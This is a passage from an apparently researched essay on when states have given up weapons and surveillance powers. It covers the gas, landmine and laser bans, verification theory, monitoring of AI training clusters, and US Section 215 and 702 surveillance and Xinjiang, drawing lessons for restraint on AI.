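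Inspectors can only oversee the destruction of weapons that a state declares. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons afterwards. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stock. The following year, people whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

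### Anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 grew out of the failure of a 1980 agreement, which allowed mines but required armies to keep them away from civilians and, in some places, to mark minefields with signs or fences. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Campaign groups then pushed for a complete ban, and 122 states signed the new treaty, which prohibits producing, stockpiling, transferring or using anti-personnel mines. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

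Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led its neighbours to reconsider their promise never to use anti-personnel mines. Russian forces used at least seven types of these mines in the first months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Finland had earlier destroyed about a million mines to comply. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

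The five countries left because mines had become useful again to states that might have to defend a long border against an enemy that had never joined the treaty. None of the five was at war, and no treaty partner had cheated them. Most members have stayed, but most don't border Russia. Scharre and Lamberth anticipated this in 2022, when they suggested that many states had signed in the calm after the Cold War because they thought they no longer needed mines.

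The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has held better. In the early 1990s, lasers were becoming good enough that armies might soon have used them to blind enemy soldiers permanently. The protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to do this, and no army is known to have fielded one, although many could build them. The ban does little to limit what armies can do, however. They may still shoot enemy soldiers dead or put them out of action with "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily.

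The laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon before anyone depends on it, but not that they would ban one they badly wanted.

### Submarines and bombers

States had much less success when they kept a weapon and tried to limit its targets. In the early twentieth century, the law of naval war required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and to ensure the safety of the crew. A submarine could hardly do either, because it relied on hiding, was easy to ram or shoot once it surfaced, and had no room for another ship's sailors.

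Early in the First World War, German submarine captains mostly followed the rules. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to treat approaching submarines as hostile, so a captain who surfaced to give a warning risked his boat. Germany wavered between restraint and attack, partly because of American protests over the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, and declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. After the war, Britain proposed to ban submarines, but France and others refused. The naval powers restated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936, even though the war had shown that captains couldn't follow them without risking their boats.

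On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey those rules. Merchant ships again carried guns, and they could now report a submarine's position by radio. Germany relaxed its orders within weeks. The United States had called submarine attacks on merchant ships inhumane in 1915, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, its navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The Nuremberg judges declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on Germany's submarine warfare, in part because the American navy had fought the same way.

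The rules on bombing cities lasted a little longer between Britain and Germany. Both accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt in September 1939 to spare civilians, though Germany soon bombed Warsaw. Only Hitler could order terror attacks on Britain. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the Blitz began within weeks. Neither government had decided beforehand that it would gain from such an exchange.

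These failures matter because restraint on AI has to apply mainly to deployment and use. The Geneva Protocol also limited only use, but it banned using gas against anyone. The rules for submarines and bombers required a commander to decide, under fire and often in the dark, whether a particular target was lawful. A rule that permitted autonomous weapons against tanks but not against people would require similar judgements.

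### Taboo, low value or fear of reprisal?

Many soldiers and diplomats would say states gave up the weapons that didn't work very well. Scharre and Lamberth treat military value as the most important influence on whether states want a ban. They point out that nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas by any measure, yet states banned gas and kept nuclear weapons because they are uniquely effective. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons also fits this view, as do the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, since those states took back a weapon when they needed it more.

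A weapon's value to a state depends on the enemy that state faces. Beginning in the early seventeenth century, Japan's rulers let firearms almost disappear. Internal peace and the lack of any serious foreign threat helped this last about 250 years. When American warships arrived in 1853, the guns defending the coast were more than 200 years old, and Japan soon began to rearm. Henry VIII of England restricted gun ownership to the rich in 1523 and dropped the restriction twenty years later, when he went to war with France.

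Gas still had military value in 1939. Even the threat of it makes soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their sight and breathing and spoil their aim. It was most useful against people without masks, and many people in the cities that both sides were bombing had none. Low value can't be the whole explanation for why gas wasn't used, since Italy and Iraq did use it.

Fear of reprisal explains the pattern of gas attacks better. States that had signed a ban used gas against enemies who could not retaliate with gas, and mostly held back against enemies who could. Scharre makes this argument in *Army of None* (2018, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals), saying that treaties mainly help states coordinate and that fear of retaliation stops them from cheating.

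Reprisals can also end restraint, as they did when Britain and Germany bombed each other's capitals. Each country could retaliate with bombs or gas, and each feared both, but only the limit on gas held. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who can't negotiate need a simple, obvious limit. "No gas" is such a limit, while allowing some gas raises questions about where, how much and against whom. Bombing had no equally clear limit, because military targets stood in and around cities and bombers often missed. Gas was also easier to control centrally than bombing, since a single lost crew could bomb London.

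Two political scientists have argued that a weapon's limited usefulness and the fear of retaliation do not fully explain why states refrain from using it. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traced how people came to see gas as different from other weapons that kill just as painfully. Diplomats had singled it out in 1899, before anyone had a working gas weapon, and governments later treated abstaining from it as a mark of civilisation. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had any. She concluded that American leaders had come to regard using them as unacceptable. Sceptics can reply that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, that there were few good targets in the jungle, and that American leaders did not want to set a precedent.

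A taboo explains some facts that the other accounts explain poorly. Armies accept a ban on expanding bullets, even though many police forces use them because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The prohibition on poison is more than two thousand years old, and nobody has a good reason why death by poison should be worse than death by shrapnel. Fear of reprisal would also have given the great powers a reason to keep their gas as a deterrent, but they destroyed it.

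The history of gas suggests that a taboo can begin as a military calculation. In 1915 armies were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know how little gas would achieve. By 1939 they knew, and each side also expected the other to retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that opinion hardened after 1945 partly because the great powers had got through a total war without using gas on one another. Disapproval alone did not prevent the use of gas in 1915, and it has not protected people whose enemies did not fear retaliation. But after governments had gone decades without using gas, disapproval made it easier for them to give up their stocks.

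This is a mixed precedent for the uses of AI that governments want most. Militaries already see value in autonomous weapons and cyber operations, so low value will not encourage restraint as it did with laser and germ weapons. Fear of reprisal could deter some attacks on a rival that has the same tools, but it gives a government no reason to stop watching its own citizens, who can't retaliate in kind.

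The table sets out what states gave up in each case and what happened when war came.

| Weapon | What states gave up | Did restraint survive war? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, Sweden | Development | No attack on Sweden has tested it |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa | Six finished bombs | No major war has tested it |
| Nuclear weapons, Ukraine | Inherited weapons | Yes so far, despite Russia's invasions |
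| Nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states | Use, by habit and without a general ban | Yes, since 1945 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiles | The Soviet Union cheated in peacetime; no large-scale use in war is known since |
| Gas, 1899 | Use in projectiles | No, it failed in the First World War |
| Gas, 1925 | Use | Largely, between powers that could retaliate; not in Ethiopia, China or the Iran–Iraq War |
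| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiles and use | Mostly, but not in Syria |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Production, stockpiles and use | Partly; five states near Russia left before any war reached them |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use | Yes so far |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | Attacks on merchant ships without warning | No, it broke down within weeks |
| Bombing, 1907 | Attacks on undefended cities | No, it failed in both world wars |

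## What separates the uses that were given up from those that were not?

States have mostly given up weapons they could do without, or whose absence from a rival's arsenal they could verify. Low military value explains much of the record, but not all of it. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the long-range missiles on which their security rested. Yet three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, although both countries saw that a race to build them could make war more likely. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to how hard each technology was to inspect.

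### Seeing enough without showing too much

An arms control agreement must let each side see enough to catch cheating, but what inspectors see may also help their government plan an attack. According to Vaynman and Volpe, two features of a technology determine how severe this tradeoff is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether factories make them differently, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour, which cargo ships lack, so foreign intelligence services can identify it from a distance. The nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both colourless, odourless liquids, so an inspector needs a sample to tell them apart. An agreement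 needs more monitoring when the uses are harder to distinguish.

Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, and it determines how much an inspection would reveal. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may learn how the army's other drones work, how many the country could build in wartime and where to bomb the production line, as well as trade secrets.

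Together, the two features give four predictions. The table adds the number of historical episodes that Vaynman and Volpe placed in each cell.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects, since states need little monitoring and it reveals little (2 episodes) | Modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections (16 episodes) |
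| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, since states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (6 episodes) | A "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them (5 episodes) |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed over time, so they split those into periods, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they wrote a case study, scored both features as high or low, and looked at what states had negotiated and what officials had said about detection and secrecy.

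The two easiest episodes were long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970, and the superpowers reached agreements on both. Most of the 16 episodes in the table's top right cell concern conventional arms such as warships, aircraft and artillery. States often limited these arms too, but protected their secrets. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go.

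Military nuclear technology is hard to tell apart from civilian nuclear technology, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept inspectors. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concerns about secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. States also reached agreements on chemical weapons and early biotechnology, which fall in the same category. Early firearms, early rockets and hypersonic vehicles do too, but states reached no agreements on them.

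The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only treaty there that limits a whole class of weapon is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

The results fit the predictions well, but the test is less demanding than it seems from the number of episodes. Vaynman and Volpe count several as neutral, because victors imposed the limits on a defeated country or because nobody had much reason to want any. They also gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores, since both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, are little used by armed forces as weapons, and are widespread in industry. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone. They explain that the chemical industry was mature by the 1990s and had few secrets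 left to protect, whereas biotechnology firms had many. That is plausible, but they learned it from the same negotiations whose outcome the scores were meant to explain.

### Technologies that changed

The rocket case shows that military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States asked to inspect both on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries limited their missiles in the SALT I and SALT II agreements.

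Space technology moved in the opposite direction, with peaceful and military uses becoming harder to tell apart. American officials had trusted their own intelligence to tell an early scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the talks of the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that disclosing information in the attempt could create an unacceptable risk.

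The missile agreements could also be explained by the superpowers having drawn level in nuclear forces, their alarm at the Cuban missile crisis, and improvements in spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate credited differences between the rockets themselves, not better cameras. Their strongest comparison is from 1979, when the same two governments signed SALT II but made little progress on anti-satellite weapons. By then, however, the governments had been negotiating about missiles for a decade.

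Military and civilian drones became harder to tell apart after 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. US agencies removed the weapons and advanced sensors from the Predator, an armed military drone, to make a civilian aircraft for disaster relief and domestic surveillance. By 2012 the main international export controls on drones covered only 7 per cent of the available systems.

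### Wanting a limit

Vaynman and Volpe hold political motives constant, so they can explain why a limit that both sides want is hard to check, but not why states want it. Scharre and Lamberth address both questions. They consider a limit desirable when a weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness includes the injuries the weapon causes, the danger to civilians, and the risk that it will upset the social order or set off a war. They consider a limit feasible when the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it in combat, others can see whether they do, and few states have to agree.

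These criteria are a checklist drawn from past cases. Scharre and Lamberth give no formula for weighing one criterion against another, so two people could apply the list to the same weapon and disagree about whether restraint will succeed. The list is more useful for identifying the obstacles to restraint.

One obstacle to restraint on AI is the difficulty of writing a clear rule. "No AI" is far less clear than "no gas", and Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge by nineteenth-century states to fight without industrialisation. A rule about one application would be clearer but hard to verify, because a bomb guided by AI may look just like one that isn't. Inspectors could examine the software, but an army could replace it as soon as they left.

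States can get round this by limiting something visible. If they were worried about swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties did the same when they limited whole classes of missile, not just the nuclear-armed ones. But an army that accepted such a ban would also lose its remotely piloted drones, so fewer states may want the broader rule, even though it is easier to verify.

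Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone, because other states can observe an attack without inspecting the weapon. They admit that this catches a violation only after the damage is done. Rules on behaviour can also break down in war, as those for submarines and bombers did. Scharre and Lamberth think such rules could work in cases such as how uncrewed warships approach other vessels. But an adversary probably couldn't see whether a country had kept AI out of its nuclear command system.

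### Valuable technologies that people turned down

Restraint can arise without a treaty. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger of technologies that people have avoided or slowed despite large benefits.

Geoengineering to reduce global warming, for example by spreading particles that reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier. But nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines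 by the usual route.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself. After about 1970, companies built fewer reactors, so they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and nuclear power remained uncompetitive in many places.

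These cases show that people can turn down enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence that actors will do so when they expect to receive the benefits themselves. Much of the gain from nuclear power would be cleaner air for everyone, and a drug company could not have charged for every life saved by having a vaccine sooner. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A government that wants to monitor its opponents would expect to benefit directly.

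The lopsided incentives may also work in reverse for security, favouring adoption. Voters can blame a minister for an attack that surveillance might have prevented, while the people harmed by excessive surveillance may never learn of it. A government that restricts its own intelligence agencies also gives up something it could use itself, unlike a nuclear regulator, which doesn't run power stations.

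### Why lists of restraint mislead in both directions

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay notes that its long list of abandoned technologies includes only publicly documented cases. A weapon that a secret committee considered and rejected may have left no accessible record, so restraint is probably more common than the list suggests.

But such lists also include things nobody wanted very much. Maas's examples range from cancelled nuclear weapons programmes to French hovertrains and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. He also lists the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for about five thousand years, but apparently nobody had thought of it, so the delay wasn't restraint. Maas acknowledges that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable, expensive or redundant. Scharre and Lamberth likewise find that many successful bans concern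 weapons that weren't particularly effective.

These errors can change the answer a lot. Suppose historians know of 40 possible weapons, and states built 20 and dropped 20. The restraint rate is then 50 per cent. If states dropped another 20 without leaving a record, the true rate is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. If instead nobody wanted 15 of the 20 dropped weapons, only 5 of the remaining 25 cases show restraint, or 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to rule out either possibility.

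Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this problem by including only technologies that states have put into military service. This excludes fanciful weapons that nobody would have built, but it also excludes any distinct type of weapon that every state rejected before fielding it, which would be the most complete form of restraint.

### Where the uses of AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone, but the case for this is stronger for some uses than for others.

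A large autonomous armed aircraft is easy to recognise as a weapon, but a small autonomous quadcopter is not. Autonomy itself is harder to see because it may lie only in software. Integration is also high, since the same navigation and image recognition software can serve many other military systems. A limit on autonomy itself therefore belongs in the dead zone, while a limit on a visible class of armed vehicle may not.

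Cyber tools are a clearer case, because companies hire testers to break into their own networks with methods and software much like an attacker's. Vaynman and Volpe therefore score cyber weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian tools and highly integrated. Inspection would be especially damaging to the inspected state, because showing a rival its unused exploits would let the rival fix the flaws they depend on.

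The dataset doesn't cover surveillance because it leaves out communications, sensors and other technology that only supports weapons. Surveillance would probably score badly on the two features. Shops, police forces and secret services can all use the same cameras, databases and language models, and a foreign inspector would have to look at intelligence files to learn how an agency used them. The distinction that matters is also different, because it is between two government uses, looking for a murderer and looking for a dissident.

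However, Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about states that don't trust each other with their secrets. A country's own judges or auditors can examine its surveillance without revealing secrets to a rival. They may still lack the access, independence or technical skill to do it well, but for them, detecting violations conflicts less with protecting secrets than it does for foreign inspectors.

Large training clusters, the thousands of chips on which companies train their most capable models, look more promising. Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology. They need a lot of power, cooling and networking equipment, so outsiders can find them more easily than software. Their purpose is harder to establish, and AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine. Vaynman and Volpe left computers out of their main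 dataset, but in a quick scoring of excluded technologies they rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Many proposals for controlling AI treat chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors treat uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports important differences: chips emit no detectable radiation, private companies lead AI development, and hardware controls may no longer contain a trained model once someone releases it. She still defends the comparison because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

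This is a modest defence, and the review can't show that nuclear-style controls would work for AI. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of their authors presumably thought the comparison useful. They still disagree about verification. Baker, whose work she reviews, argued in 2023 that if states concentrate on chips and develop the methods early, the difficulties might shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Hickey wants developers to make civilian and military systems easier to tell apart. Civilian and military rockets became easier to tell apart as their designs and launch sites diverged, but a state that wants to hide military work has reason to keep its military AI systems looking like civilian ones.

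Better technology may not settle the matter, according to Daley (2026), because better analysis helps monitors learn a country's secrets as well as detect violations. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To find undeclared runs, monitors would want records of how each country uses its chips. Those records could also reveal how fast a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

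An invented example shows how this could prevent an agreement. Suppose one government insists on a 60 per cent chance of catching an undeclared run, and the other will give up at most 35 points' worth of secrets. Each batch of records adds 2 percentage points to the chance of detection and reveals 1 point of secrets. The governments can agree, because 30 batches are enough and reveal only 30 points. Now suppose better software gets 3 percentage points of detection from each batch, but also 2 points of secrets. Twenty batches are then enough, but they reveal 40 points, so the agreement fails. If the software got 4 percentage points of detection from each batch, the governments could still agree, because 15 batches would be enough and would reveal only 30 points. Better monitoring therefore makes agreement harder only if it increases the secrets revealed per batch by a larger proportion than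 it increases detection.

People can also disagree about how high the chance of detecting cheating needs to be. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a limit on AI could likewise describe ever more elaborate ways to cheat and demand more access each time, which would make the other side more afraid of spying. Heavier penalties might offset these demands by letting governments accept a lower chance of detection.

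Daley bases his warning on earlier negotiations, and nobody has yet tested it on an AI agreement. He also assumes that both countries want some notice of what the other is doing. The limit would become less effective over time, because more efficient training gets more capability from the same computing power, and some models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question.

Daley's main remedy is monitoring that reveals whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the country check what the monitors have collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this would work against a state. He also wants governments, companies and scientists to test the methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban over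 two decades, a pace he considers far too slow for AI.

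## Does terrorism drive the adoption of mass surveillance?

Limits on domestic surveillance depend on courts, legislatures and voters, and a terrorist attack can make all of them more willing to allow it.

On the usual account, legislators grant emergency powers quickly after an attack, and the powers stay when the danger recedes. The economist Robert Higgs called this persistence a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how American government grew through wars and depressions. He argued that government shrank after each crisis, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. Agencies set up in an emergency acquired staff and clients who defended them, and the public got used to the agencies' work.

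Higgs's theory allows for some retreat, so it is easy to confirm and one cancelled programme doesn't refute it. A harder test is whether agencies have ever lost a power they wanted to keep.

### The United States after 2001

The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had asked for some of the Act's powers in the 1990s without success, so the attacks changed what Congress would accept more than what officials wanted. Congress gave 16 of the provisions an expiry date so that it could reconsider them in calmer times, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

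The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk in October 2001, on the president's authority. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents.

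The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch, then investigated with access to classified files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) confirmed that the NSA collected records of most Americans' calls under court orders renewed about every ninety days. The board could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego man who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme.

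Three of PCLOB's five members recommended ending the programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised it, and Congress replaced it through the USA Freedom Act. Under the new programme, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA could request those within two steps of a suspect. If every phone is in touch with 100 others, one suspect leads to 100 phones at the first step and 10,000 at the second. The real numbers were much larger. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the NSA had received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers. That is at least 484,000 numbers per target, according to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, though robocalls probably inflate the figure.

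The new programme cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Setzer (2020) recounted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The programme therefore cost roughly $50 million for each report that contained new information. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) attributed part of the low yield to changes in technology since the original programme. The NSA had also found that companies were sending it records it had no right to receive, and in 2018 it deleted everything it had collected since 2015. It suspended the programme in early 2019 and, according to PCLOB, decommissioned the equipment.

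The 2015 change counts as restraint, because Congress ended a working NSA system that the government had defended in court. But Congress gave up little, since the board had found little value in the system. The 2019 shutdown was not restraint, because the NSA was dropping a tool that had failed. That August the administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the programme's legal authority permanent. Congress let it expire in March 2020, during a dispute over other changes to surveillance law.

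In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency set up an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral, to run a more ambitious program called Total Information Awareness. It was to develop software that would search travel bookings, bank transactions, medical files and other records for signs of terrorist planning. After a public outcry, Congress cut off the office's funding in September 2003 and it closed, but a classified annex to the law let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that two of the main projects had moved to a research unit at the NSA, where they were called Basketball and Topsail.

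This only changed the software's label. Congress did stop the Pentagon from openly building a single system to search Americans' private records, which was a limited restraint. But agencies can still get many such records by buying data, a practice Amodei cited in refusing to support mass domestic surveillance. These purchases have expanded with little oversight, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

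### Section 702, a law that lapsed without stopping anything

The most important surviving power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. After the 2001 attacks, the government began a secret wiretapping programme as an emergency measure, and, as Mother Jones notes, Congress introduced Section 702 in 2008 to legalise it after the fact.

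When a foreign target writes to an American, both sides of the exchange go into the database, where the FBI can search for the American by name. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, from the newsletter Locke Step, cites an April 2022 surveillance court opinion that documented more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for three groups that Congress did not have in mind when it passed the law: people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

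Section 702 came up for renewal in 2026, and Congress failed to agree. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) describes how, in April, lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement for FBI searches held out until their colleagues settled for a ten-day extension. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the later votes. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for an extension to 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches but no warrant requirement. On 5 June the Senate voted 52–47 against taking it up. The House then rejected even a three-week extension, 218–198, and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

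Opposition to the bill was only partly a matter of principle. According to Locke Step, House Democrats had said they would not support any extension unless President Trump withdrew his choice for acting intelligence director, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement.

The lapse has changed little in practice. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains that a special court approves certifications each year that set the scope of collection, and that the law lets collection continue until they expire. The court had approved a new set in March, which runs until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially, Banner and Backbone reported. He still wanted a prompt renewal because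 companies might otherwise refuse to comply.

Clayton, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to act by 9 December. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* on a plan to extend Section 702 through the annual defence bill, before Democratic majorities take over in January and probably demand stricter rules. As of 18 November, it was unclear whether the bill would include the extension.

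The lapse is therefore not restraint, at least until March 2027. The main disagreement is over whether the FBI needs a warrant to search the database for Americans, and few people in Congress want to end the collection of foreigners' messages. A warrant rule would be restraint, since the FBI has the database and wants to search it freely. But the rule would limit only one use of a system both sides expect to keep.

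### The officials' case

Officials who defend these programmes object to how critics count successes. Rachel Brand, one of the two PCLOB members who voted against ending the telephone programme, argued that a preventive tool should be judged on its long-term value, not only on whether it has already stopped a plot. Investigators can also use records to rule out suspects or to establish that a plot abroad has no helpers at home.

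This is a reasonable point, but it can also be used to defend a programme that never works. More specifically, officials argued that bulk records would have revealed the location of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 2001 hijackers, who phoned a safe house in Yemen while living in San Diego. The board replied that the agencies already knew about Mihdhar and had failed to share what they knew.

The evidence for Section 702 is much better. In a separate report in July 2014, the board found about 30 cases in which the programme had provided the first clue to unknown terrorists or plots. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's e-mail address in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi wrote to it for help making explosives. The FBI stopped him before he could bomb the New York subway.

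Officials also say misuse has become rare. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches now comply with the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports of an undisclosed ruling in which a court criticised the government for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. A compliance rate does not include unrecorded searches.

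After 2001 the US government adopted both Section 702, which helped to find terrorists, and a telephone programme that hardly did. Fear of another attack was enough to start either. Usefulness seems to have mattered more later, since the telephone programme is gone and Section 702 has defenders in both parties. But the value of Section 702 no longer depends mainly on terrorism. Officials said in 2023 that information from it had gone into 59 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2022, and these also covered foreign governments, hackers and weapons programmes. As in Higgs's ratchet, the power outlasted the emergency because agencies found other uses for it.

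### Xinjiang

China also had several attacks. In October 2013 attackers drove a car into a crowd in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and in May attackers with vehicles and explosives killed 39 at a market in Ürümqi, the capital of the north-western region of Xinjiang. The government blamed separatists among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the region, and announced a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism that May.

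By 2017 Xinjiang's police were using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phone searches and flagged people for officers to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app and found that it prompted officers to look into people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had stopped using a smartphone. Researchers estimate that the authorities detained a million people or more in camps.

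The attacks came first, but much of the surveillance didn't follow directly from them. The authorities had already put tens of thousands of cameras in Ürümqi after almost 200 people died in riots there in 2009. The harshest measures began after Chen Quanguo became the region's party leader in August 2016, more than two years after the market attack. Greitens, Lee and Yazici argued in *International Security* in 2020 that Chinese leaders had come to fear Uyghur contacts with militants abroad, so terrorism may explain some of the later change. But it cannot explain why the police treated heavy electricity use as suspicious or watched a whole population. The government also wanted to suppress separatism and assimilate the Uyghurs, and it used the same tools for both aims.

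### Facial recognition and protest in the rest of China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) directly measures the effect of dissent on police purchases in China. It tests whether a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, bought more from facial-recognition companies in the quarter after it had more unrest. The study uses 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020, divided into protests, demands and threats such as boycotts. Its data on purchases by the police and other security bodies come from a search of almost three million government contracts.

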